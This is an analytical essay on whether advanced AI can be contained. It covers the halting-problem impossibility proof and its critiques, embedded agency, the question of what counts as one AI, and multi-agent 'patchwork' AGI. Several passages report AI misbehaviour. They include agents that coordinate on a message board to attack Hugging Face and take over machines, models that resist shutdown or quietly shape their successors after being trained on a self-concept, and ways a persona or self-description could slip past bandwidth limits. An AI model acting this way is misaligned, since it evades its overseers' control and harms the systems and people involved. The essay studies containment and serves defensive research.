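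This strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it otherwise.

The proof that nobody can write Harm uses a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which runs a program T on an input I and then does something that harms people. T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore harms people only if T stops, allowing the second step to run.

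Anyone with the Harm test could find out whether T stops by testing whether HaltHarm is harmful. If T were the program that searches the even numbers, the result would settle a question that has been open for nearly three centuries. The same method would work for every other program and input, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no Harm test can be right about every program.

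The result also applies to containment as Alfonseca and colleagues define it. If Control worked perfectly, people could find out whether any program was harmful by giving it to Control and seeing whether Control allowed it to run. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program on any input and that at least one harmful operation is available to it. Under these assumptions, it could run any version of HaltHarm.

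Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to questions about what programs compute. If some programs have a property that depends on what they compute and others don't, no general method can correctly determine which ones do.

The argument requires a test that works for any program, on inputs as complex as the world, running on a machine with unlimited memory. The test must always give an answer, with no false positives or false negatives. The argument also treats containing an AI as a matter of predicting what it will do.

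### One program or every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected to the first of these demands in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), soon after the paper appeared. The response points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers routinely predict some of the consequences of running a particular program, though they can't predict what every possible program will do. They have even proved that an operating system was correctly implemented.

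Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They acknowledge that formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, works for restricted software such as train scheduling. But they think it is unusable for a superintelligence, which would need a general programming language and information about the whole world to help with epidemics or climate change.

CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people act for reasons and don't choose programs at random.

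This logic is right, but the restriction would make today's coding agents less useful, because their usefulness comes from being able to write and run almost any program. Limiting what those programs can affect seems more practical than limiting which ones an agent can write. CSER also concedes that a complex AI may have consequences nobody foresees, even if no theorem prevents people from foreseeing them.

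### A test that may refuse

The requirement that the test always answer correctly is easier to give up. A cautious test could approve only programs it has verified to be safe and reject the rest. It could avoid approving any harmful program this way, though it would also reject many harmless ones.

Alfonseca and colleagues say that people using approximate methods would still have to accept a small but positive error rate. That is true if refusing a harmless program counts as an error. But every error could be of that kind without contradicting their theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that some harmful programs must get through.

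Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, says in the press release that the containment program is unusable because, until it answers, people can't tell whether it is still analysing the threat or has stopped to contain the AI. But operators can set a deadline, keep the AI's program switched off during the check, and leave it off if no answer comes in time.

A small example shows how such a test avoids the halting problem. Suppose a contained AI writes programs, and a checker decides which of them the operators' computer will run. The checker has two rules:

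- The program must declare a limit of at most one million steps.
- It may use only instructions from a short list. These let it do arithmetic, repeat steps, use its own block of memory and set a single output bit, which starts at 0. No instruction gives access to files, a network or a clock.

The checker reads the code once from beginning to end, so it always finishes. The computer counts the program's steps and stops it at the limit. The computer shows the bit at a fixed time, so the program can't signal anything by finishing early.

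If the AI submits HaltHarm, the checker refuses it because the harmful operation isn't on the list, so it doesn't have to work out whether T would stop. If the AI replaced the harmful operation with "set the bit to 1" and declared a step limit, the checker would admit the program. A result of 1 would mean that T had stopped within the limit, but a result of 0 would leave open whether T stops later, so the program wouldn't solve the halting problem.

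The checker would reject a harmless program that sorts a list of names, because the sorted list is longer than one bit. It would also reject a harmless calculation that needs two million steps. This system doesn't contain the AI under Alfonseca and colleagues' definition, which requires it to allow every harmless run. It might still be good enough for an operator who wanted the AI to answer a few yes-or-no questions.

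The checker limits how much comes out, but it can't ensure that the bit is true or harmless. If the bit controlled a dam's floodgates, one wrong value could kill people. Operators would have to choose questions for which they could safely act on either answer, and count the runs, since a thousand runs release a thousand bits. Apart from the bit, the computer would have to meet the noninterference condition.

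### Finite machines

Turing's proof applies to an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. Watching it for 2^M steps would therefore show whether it ever stops, so its halting problem is decidable in principle.

That doesn't help in practice, because a computer with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

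A version of Turing's argument also applies when a checker only has to predict a limited number of a program's steps. Suppose a checker takes at most a million steps to predict what any program will do in its first ten million. Somebody could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, all within ten million steps. So a checker that is right about every program can't be much faster than the programs it checks. Melo and colleagues describe a similar adversary, an AI model that contains the code of its own verifier. They add that checking one computer would take a much larger computer, which would need checking in turn.

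This is a good reason not to rely on a small, fast program to predict everything a large one will do. The adversary has much less effect on a cautious checker, because being impossible to predict only gets it refused.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the practical difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they stop. When they wrote the paper, nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 programs with just five internal states ran forever. They think it reasonable to assume that inspecting a superintelligence would be harder. It probably would be, but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases by working on particular programs, even though there is still no general method.

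### Barriers that don't predict

A computer with no connection to the outside blocks harmful and harmless messages alike, so its operators don't need a Harm test to tell them apart, just as a concrete wall stops a car without anyone having to predict where the driver was going. Whether the barrier holds depends on hardware, software and people, not on the halting problem.

The proof relies on this kind of isolation, because HaltHarm's first step is harmless only if T can't affect the outside world. Before giving the proof, Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that people have perfectly contained a superintelligence, and ask whether experts could verify that it was safe to let out. So the theorem is more about the decision to release an AI, or to act on its output, than about the box. Alfonseca and colleagues' objections to the box itself are much the same as Chalmers's.

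Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives another reason to question the definition of containment. He argues that a contained machine must not reveal secrets in its answer or while it is working. Two programs might always give the same answers, although one of them writes a secret in memory, where anyone watching could read it, and erases it before answering. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program computes, and containment also depends on how the program computes it. Fox concludes that the theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable.

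Fox is right about Rice's theorem, but the argument from HaltHarm doesn't depend on it. If running T leaks nothing by itself, a program that runs T and then publishes a secret is contained exactly when T never stops. So a general test for Fox's kind of containment is probably impossible too. Fox suspects the same, but partly because of the AI-box games, which are evidence about how people respond to persuasion and can't show that a mathematical problem is undecidable.

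### Building systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every possible AI, and conclude that developers should build systems whose properties they can prove from the start. Developers would begin with components that have the required property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way without needing a test that works for all programs.

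Melo and colleagues emphasise the property of halting. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always halts. In principle people could check its output for every possible input, but a network that reads 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2^8,000 possible inputs, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation, in which a second program, the judge, examines each output as it appears. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless default.

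This works if the judge also finishes and correctly identifies acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues say defining the judge is the main difficulty. Requiring a number between 0 and 1 is easy, but defining a safe blueprint is much harder, and proof-checked answers have the same limit.

Agents bring the original problem back, because the harness calls the model again and again, and although each call finishes, nothing guarantees that the loop will end. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter that forces the system into a final state when it reaches a limit. They also propose giving the AI a reward that falls ever faster over time, so that continuing eventually isn't worthwhile. The falling reward works only if the AI cares about it, so the counter, which works whatever the AI wants, is stronger.

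Limiting the steps or computing power of each run doesn't limit what a group of agents can do together. A system that always halts can also do plenty of damage before it stops, and the harmful step in HaltHarm takes only a finite time. Guaranteed halting makes it decidable whether an AI's behaviour is acceptable, though the answer may still take far too long to compute. Melo and colleagues accept that halting doesn't make the behaviour acceptable.

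### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes beyond containment and argues that people can't fully control advanced AI by any means. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place, and under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that exercise would help. Yampolskiy thinks that every arrangement gives up some safety or some control.

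His argument against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders an AI to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying. This shows that no machine can follow every conceivable order, but an AI that followed every order except self-contradictory ones would give its operators all the control they could use.

He also offers a proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof rules out predicting all of its decisions, but people can often predict an outcome without knowing the steps. A beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will make. Containment requires operators to predict only that the AI won't cross the boundary.

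Yampolskiy adds impossibility results from many other fields, including voting theory, control theory and physics, and says that solving the control problem would imply that several of them are wrong. That follows only if controlling an AI requires what those theorems rule out. Arrow's theorem, for example, shows that no voting system can combine people's preferences while meeting certain reasonable conditions. This is a problem for building an AI meant to serve everyone's values at once, but not for containing an AI on a computer with no network connection.

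Sawsan Haider makes a similar case specifically about containment, but defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, a standard that containment is almost certain to fail. Yampolskiy's standard is also very high, because he holds that partial safety doesn't exist where human extinction is possible. He accepts that people might achieve "safer AI", but not AI that is 100% safe. Someone willing to accept a small risk in return for large benefits could agree with all his theorems and still build a containment system.

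Yampolskiy himself recognises the main limit of the computability argument. He writes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result, "but only for arbitrary programs", and he agrees with safety researchers that designers can, in theory, choose which program to build. But he doubts that they will choose a safe one. A large machine learning conference might have 10,000 people at its main event and 100 at its safety workshop. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, he calculates, the chance that the first AGI's makers had designed it for safety from the start would be at most about 9%.

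Attendance at a workshop is weak evidence about who will build the first AGI or how. An AI whose makers neglected safety is also one particular program, not an "arbitrary program" in the mathematical sense, so the theorem leaves open whether people could verify it.

### Where the practical dispute lies

A better reason for pessimism is that developers train a neural network rather than write its weights line by line, and then have to try to work out what it has learned. Fox worries that future systems may be so hard to understand that they might as well have come from outer space. If so, people could be unable to verify the particular AI they have, even though no theorem forbids it. Better methods of inspecting or designing networks could remove this obstacle.

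No future discovery will overturn the proof that no general Harm test exists. But people can still disagree about whether they can verify enough of an AI's outputs to make it useful, how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse, and whether the physical barriers will hold. Containment will seem hopeless to someone who thinks a cautious checker would refuse nearly everything useful, but not to someone who only needs the AI to factor numbers and write short proofs.

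Alfonseca and colleagues concede that computability theory can't settle whether a superintelligence would be safe in practice. They note that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, since systems that learn are harder to predict. Another difference is that OpenAI's agents spent days searching for weaknesses in the systems around them, which most phone apps don't do.

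## Whether a capable AI is one bounded thing

Alfonseca and colleagues' proof treats the AI as one program on one machine, and so do most proposals for containing one. But an agent today may have its weights in a data centre and its harness on a laptop, and run its commands in a sandbox somewhere else, with thousands of copies running at once. Theorists in several fields doubt that there is a definite thing to enclose. If they're right, containment may be a confused idea, or operators may only have to put the boundary somewhere else.

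### An agent made of the same stuff as its box

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. Her mind is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, so both she and events in the world can alter it.

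AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, resembles Alexei. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from its environment. It considers every program that could be producing what it observes, giving a program of ℓ bits a starting probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ), and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. A box for AIXI would be easy to specify, because all its effects pass through the action channel. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI also believes that it acts on the environment from outside, where nothing can overwrite the rule by which it acts.

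Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its calculation. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI isn't one of these. Theorems that assume the true world is among those AIXI considers therefore don't apply there. Cohen and colleagues' proof about the agent in a sealed room needs a similar assumption.

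Real agents are part of their environment, like Emmy in Demski and Garrabrant's example. They describe such an embedded agent as having no well-defined input and output channels, being smaller than its environment, being able to reason about and improve itself, and being made of the same kinds of parts as its surroundings. Most of these properties make containment harder. Changes in a processor's heat can act as a channel that nobody defined, and an agent's programs and its sandbox are both software, often on the same computer. But the agent's small size helps the operators, because an agent that can't hold a complete model of the world can't be sure which of its actions would get past a barrier, although the operators have the same limitation.

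There is no settled account of what it means for such an agent to choose well. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and can prove statements about its own code. In logic, "if I take the $10, I will get nothing" counts as true if the agent never takes the $10. An agent that proves this statement, along with the true one that taking the $5 yields $5, will take the $5, which makes the first statement true. Demski and Garrabrant show that one simple agent of this kind will always find the proof if it searches long enough. A safety proof that starts by assuming "the agent will choose the best action" therefore has a gap in its first step, before the part about the box.

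Copying an AI also makes its boundary unclear. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will make the same decisions. Whether the first robot controls one body or two depends on where it draws the boundary around itself. Two such copies could coordinate their actions from separate sealed boxes without exchanging a message.

None of this rules out containment. Prisons hold people even though prisoners and prisons are made of the same kinds of atoms. But an embedded agent isn't separate from its environment by definition, so operators have to build and maintain that separation. Chalmers's simulated world was an attempt to do this. An AI whose processes run outside the simulation is separate from the simulated world, like Alexei, but it is still embedded in the data centre, like Emmy.

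Garrabrant later developed a way to draw a boundary around an agent without pretending that the agent is outside the world. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses these "Cartesian frames" to model agents. A frame has a set A of things the agent might do, a set E of states its environment might be in, and a table showing the world that results from each pair. For a very simple box, the table might be:

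| | Cable connected | Cable cut |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends a file | The file leaves | The file stays |
| Agent does nothing | The file stays | The file stays |

Operators contain the agent by choosing an environment in which every action it can take has an acceptable result, for example by cutting the cable. If A is the set of the agent's possible actions, S is the set of acceptable worlds, and a·e is the world that results from action a in environment e, then operators need an e for which a·e is in S for every a in A.

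The rows could list everything that a thousand copies might do together, not just the choices of a single agent. But the operators must be able to hold the column fixed. If the agent can get somebody to reconnect the cable, the operators can no longer choose the column "cable cut". An embedded agent may well have options like that.

### What has the aims

Kulveit (2025) argues in *The Pando Problem* that AI safety research borrows its idea of an individual from human beings. When a climber reaches the top of Everest, nobody asks whether the body, the mind or the motive got there, because these go together in a person, though they can be separate in an AI. Kulveit compares AI to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but by some estimates the whole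 grove is the largest organism on Earth.

Foresters can manage Pando without settling which description is right. They have to deal with a particular trunk to keep it from falling on a house, and with the roots to stop the grove from spreading. Operators can likewise choose a boundary for an AI once they know what they want to prevent.

Philosophers have mostly come to the question through conversation. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) observes that bodiless, mind-like things used to belong to science fiction and theology, such as Aquinas's study of angels, and now belong to everyday life. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, which he calls a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, goes through the alternatives that Chalmers rejects:

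- The model can't be what answers, because weights are only numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them.
- A particular machine won't do either. It serves many conversations at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another unnoticed.
- A virtual instance, meaning one model running on changing hardware, fails because a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation without seeming to end whatever the user was talking to.

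A thread is a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. For a coding agent like Codex, the harness stores that conversation. If Chalmers is right that programmers are dealing with a thread, then they are dealing with something that continues through the harness, which developers deliberately keep outside the sandbox.

Congdon likes the idea of a thread but doubts that it is a stable unit. He notes that many models already send different tokens to different parts of the network. He expects the text would stay coherent even if two companies' models took turns at every token, so any real thread might last for only one token. He also points out that a user can tell a model to act as a programming-language interpreter and output only code, which removes the helpful assistant while the thread continues. This second objection matters more for containment,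 because one sentence of input can change an agent's apparent aims without moving any of its files or processes.

Chalmers claims only that language models have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that people can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires. Congdon objects that this standard is too low, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map would meet it. A low standard is useful for containment, which should work whether or not the system has a mind.

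Each candidate for the thing with aims calls for a different kind of isolation:

| Candidate | What isolating it would take | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Securing every stored copy, which is impossible once the developer has published them | Passwords, programs and notes left by earlier runs |
| One instance or thread | Ending the run and locking away its record | Every other instance of the model |
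| A persona, the character that a model presents | Controlling its instructions, its training examples and the records of its conversations | Other personas that the same weights can produce |
| A group of instances | Ending every member's run and clearing everything they share | Weights from which a new group could form |

The persona is the hardest to contain. Kulveit thinks someone with enough recorded conversations could probably recreate a persona fairly faithfully by training a different model on them. The recordings could leave legitimately as ordinary chat logs, while the original weights never moved. The copy wouldn't have all of the original's abilities, so this matters most if the danger lies in the persona's aims and the new model is already capable.

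### What a model takes itself to be

An AI might also treat one of these candidates as itself, and this could affect what it resists. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five versions of each of five open-weight models. Each version learned to describe itself as a different thing: its weights, a single running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. It learned this from 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to and when that thing ends, which contained nothing about wanting to survive.

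Hao and Ho then gave the models hypothetical decisions. In one, a maintainer proposed to end what the model identified with while keeping everything else the same. In others, the maintainer proposed to shut the model down and give its work to an identical or an unrelated system, or to make an unneeded copy of it. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Identifies with | Change in refusals to end it, in points | Says an identical copy is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement | Approves a needless copy of itself |
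|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | n/a | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| Running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, training made the models less likely to object when the maintainer proposed to end something they had not learned to identify with, so it didn't make them more protective in general. In another scenario, the models chose how to set up a more capable successor. Those that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43–48% of answers, compared with 4% for the untrained models, although the operator had asked for something else.

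The models answered multiple-choice questions without tools or access to their own weights, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so the results don't show whether any model would act this way. But they suggest that "escape" and "shutdown" could mean different things to systems that run on identical hardware. This is a problem for the incentive methods on Bostrom's list, because a threat of deletion would do little to deter an AI that identified with its goal and knew that another system was pursuing it.

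Developers might try to choose a self-description that makes containment easier, but the table shows a trade-off. Models that identified with one running process were the least keen of the trained versions on copying themselves, but they objected most to having that process ended.

The training set was also small. If each dialogue took up 500 bytes, the 1,200 dialogues would total 600 kilobytes, which even the slow covert channel described earlier could send in about a day. The dialogues changed only how existing models described themselves, which is far less than a whole character. Somebody outside would also have to train a model on them. Still, bandwidth limits that protect weights very well would do little to stop a self-description from spreading.

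### Ability that no single agent has

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the field's older habit of imagining a superintelligence as a single rational mind pursuing a goal. He starts from how developers produce AI systems and what the systems do. He describes many of them as "quite unlike minds" because they provide services by performing tasks. A service does a limited job with limited resources and time. Enough services together could automate nearly everything people do, even though no single one had an open-ended aim.

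Dividing AI into separate services makes containment easier in one way. A translation service needs no access to payroll records, and if it has no plans beyond the current document, it has no reason to escape. But an operator who has contained each service separately has not examined what the services can do together.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind think AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. Their example is a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the calculations. Together, the agents can produce the report even if none of them could do so alone.

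They expect this mainly because companies often prefer a cheap specialised system to an expensive general one. Shared standards also make it easy for agents to find and hire one another. General ability might then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when somebody adds a better program for dividing up tasks. There might be no clear moment when it arrives, and people might not notice it.

That undermines a common use of containment, which is to hold a new system in a test laboratory until its developer knows what it can do. Every agent in a patchwork could rightly pass its own tests, and those tests might still not reveal what the agents can do together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest measuring what groups of agents can do, and watching for clusters that exchange a lot of traffic over a long period.

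The proposed remedy is still containment, on a larger scale. Agents would trade services in a market separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and each agent would also have its own sandbox. Agents that run code could reach agents that hold data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Automatic brakes would engage if traffic rose sharply or agents began to create new agents too quickly.

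Dividing agents into compartments leaves an operator fewer connections to guard. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board could form 719,400 pairs. If an operator split them into 12 compartments of 100 and allowed traffic between compartments only through gateways, it would have 66 pairs of compartments to guard. Each compartment would still contain 4,950 pairs of agents, but agents conspiring in one would have to go through a gateway to recruit from another.

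Tomašev and colleagues argue that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible interactions instead of a hidden thought process. This is partly convincing, since messages between agents at least give people something to inspect. But OpenAI's staff saw signs of the message board and twice failed to understand what it meant, and agents can also communicate through things that don't look like messages.

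The market has economic value only if it affects the world outside, so it would also face the difficulty that Chalmers found with his simulated world. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. People could approve the important actions, but the group concedes that a capable system might overwhelm them with requests or manipulate them.

They would also give each agent an unforgeable identity registered to a legal owner. That helps with responsibility, but the identity may not refer to anything stable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who study how the law should decide which AI caused a harm, note that a "single" agent is already often a collection of instances of several models, and that AIs can copy, split and merge. Unless the register recorded each of these changes, one name might soon refer to a very different collection.

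### Influence without an escape

On a social account, AI's power comes from the organisations that adopt it. If AI is a normal technology, like electricity, its effects depend on who installs it, who comes to rely on it and what the law allows. In another version, AI is a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, organises what many people know. In either version, a mediocre system that decides who gets a mortgage has much more power than a brilliant one in a locked laboratory, which has almost none.

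Suppose a bank uses a model to rank mortgage applications. At first its loan officers check every ranking. They overrule fewer each year, and the bank stops replacing officers who retire. Ten years later, nobody there can assess an application without the model. The model has never sent an unapproved message or exceeded its permissions, but the bank has lost much of its ability to decide for itself.

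The same could happen across a society without any plan. Kulveit compares AIs to European colonists, who often didn't coordinate but shared assumptions and incentives, and together transformed continents. Tomašev and colleagues also imagine a group of agents that sets its own objectives and gives people only narrow jobs, such as tasks that need hands. These agents wouldn't have to break out, because people would have connected them to the world themselves.

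This is a strong criticism of containment research. A box enforces the limits that operators choose, and it doesn't help if they choose badly. But the bank's problem is also about a boundary between the decisions a model may make and those that need a person. Laws, contracts and staffing rules would have to enforce that boundary, and a sandbox could contribute very little.

The social account explains sudden events less well. OpenAI's agents had no official role at Hugging Face and nobody there relied on them, yet they took control of machines within days. People may also adopt AI faster than they adopted electricity. Tomašev and colleagues expect a network of agents to remain sparse while agents are costly to install, but warn that it could outgrow its safeguards if common standards make connecting them nearly effortless.

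Pittman and Soboleski (2018), in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, criticise containment research for assuming that an AGI will harm people on purpose and for viewing the danger through an "anthropomorphic lens". The criticism about intent is somewhat justified for writing about imprisoned superintelligences, but less so for containment itself, which is supposed to work whatever the system is trying to do, including getting a good score on a test.

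Pittman and Soboleski's scheme allows for more than one adversary, because it counts an AGI as either an individual or a "swarm". But it also treats humans, AGIs and the "cyber world" as three separate categories, and distinguishes entities partly by location. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy doesn't fit this scheme because she is part of the world she acts on, and neither does an agent whose weights, harness and commands are on three different computers.

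### Which view fits the agents of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is a good test for these theories, because people could describe the attacker in so many ways.

The weights alone don't fully explain how the agents behaved. The agents ran on two models, and most of those active on the board joined in, but some refused. OpenAI's preliminary tests suggest that changing the harness and instructions can greatly weaken the tendency to attack infrastructure. If the weights alone determined the agents' aim, such a change shouldn't have made so much difference. It's more accurate to describe the weights as able to produce many patterns of behaviour, some far more dangerous than others.

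Treating each instance as a separate AI explains part of what happened. Every run had its own task and budget, and each refusal happened in a particular run. But hundreds of agents put their own tasks aside to help with the attack, and some gave up their remaining budgets for experiments that benefited the rest. This would have been hard to predict from one agent's instructions alone.

The group is the best unit for explaining how the attack happened, because the agents divided the work and passed results to one another. But it had no clear boundary. Some agents read the board and left, and one that had stopped went ahead after another told it to. The group existed only through the shared service, the running instances and the models' habits. When staff cleared the board but kept the same models and a shared service, a new group formed within about a day of the tests resuming.

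How people describe the attacker also affects how far they can trust the investigation. Wijk and colleagues used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records. Those agents had nothing to do with the attack if each instance is a separate individual, but if the weights are the individual, the investigators used one of the attackers to read the evidence. The investigators could check whether the agents lied without deciding which description was true.

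OpenAI also responded without a theory of identity, and each step it took dealt with a different candidate for what the AI is. Stopping the tests ended the instances, locking down the weights made it harder to start them again, and rebuilding the package service removed what the group had stored there.

### A boundary on what passes

Supporters of containment can therefore answer that a boundary doesn't have to match where a self begins and ends. A laboratory may grow billions of bacteria in a single flask, where they divide, die and exchange genes. The staff contain them by filtering the air, sterilising the waste and controlling who goes in and out, without having to decide whether the culture is one organism or many. An AI laboratory could likewise control the data, commands and money that cross its boundary, however many agents are inside and whatever they count as themselves.

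This reply has good theoretical support. Operators can require noninterference of a whole group of users at once, and the rows of a Cartesian frame can list joint actions. Tomašev and colleagues' market applies the same idea on a large scale by regulating what agents do to one another and to the outside world.

I think containment avoids most of the puzzles about identity if the boundary encloses everything that can exchange information freely, which might be a whole cluster instead of one sandbox. Operators still need to know where the weights and instances are, but only to place the boundary, and an inventory is enough for that.

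The comparison with microbes has limits, however. A filter can stop bacteria because every bacterium is larger than the filter's pores, but a dangerous sentence may be the same length as a harmless one, pass through the same approved channel, and be dangerous only because of who reads it. Laboratories can also send out something useful that is no longer alive, such as a vaccine made from killed bacteria. A number that anyone can check by multiplication is a fair equivalent, but a working agent that has to act in the outside world is not.

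#### Acting in step without a signal

A boundary on flows also can't separate systems that behave alike because they learned the same things. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence. It's hard to have a real fight because the same brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do. He worries that plans for setting AIs against each other could fail for a similar reason, even if the AIs never communicate.

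Suppose a company has two AI reviewers in separate sealed systems, and each misses 5% of the dangerous requests it sees. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.25% of these requests. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, both will miss the same 5%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Perfect isolation wouldn't improve this, because the copies make the same mistakes without any signal passing between them.

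The company could use models from different developers, though these often learn from similar data by similar methods. It could also plant dangerous requests and count how often both reviewers miss the same one. The boundary would still limit what each reviewer could affect, but the company shouldn't count two sealed copies as two independent safeguards.

#### When there is little left outside

The reply fails most seriously when an AI is already part of the services its operators would have to seal it from. For example, a regional health service might use agents built on one family of models to book appointments, check prescriptions, order supplies and sort the staff's email. If an investigation found a dangerous flaw in these models, the engineers could know exactly which flows to cut, but cutting them would stop the service from booking appointments, checking prescriptions and ordering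 supplies.

The earlier table would still have a column in which nothing the agents do can cause harm, because somebody can switch everything off. But patients would then miss their treatment, so that column isn't acceptable either. The flow-based reply assumes that operators can choose a safe state of the environment whose consequences they can accept. As people hand over more work, fewer such states remain, and containment can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up.

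A laboratory can seal gut bacteria in a flask, but doctors can't seal off the bacteria in a patient's gut and still have them help with digestion. Any treatment the doctors use affects both the patient and the bacteria, so they have to judge how much the patient can tolerate.

The tools for cutting the flows may depend on the same agents. If agents maintained the firewall, sorted the security alerts and wrote the software updates, the health service would need the agents it was trying to isolate. Tomašev and colleagues note that stopping a collective requires operators to track every process an agent has started or delegated elsewhere, and to have a safe way to resume if the stop was a mistake.

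Organisations can avoid some of this by planning early. The health service could use different models for different jobs, keep a paper method for prescriptions and practise working without the agents for a day each year. It could also refuse to let the agents run the equipment that would cut them off. These measures cost money and reduce the convenience that made the agents attractive, and they are much easier to adopt before the old staff and systems have gone.

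The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose has an emergency brake for a crisis of this kind. At its strongest setting, the brake would pause all non-essential activity by agents. But if a health service could no longer treat patients without its agents, it would have to class most of their work as essential, and the brake would not stop that work.
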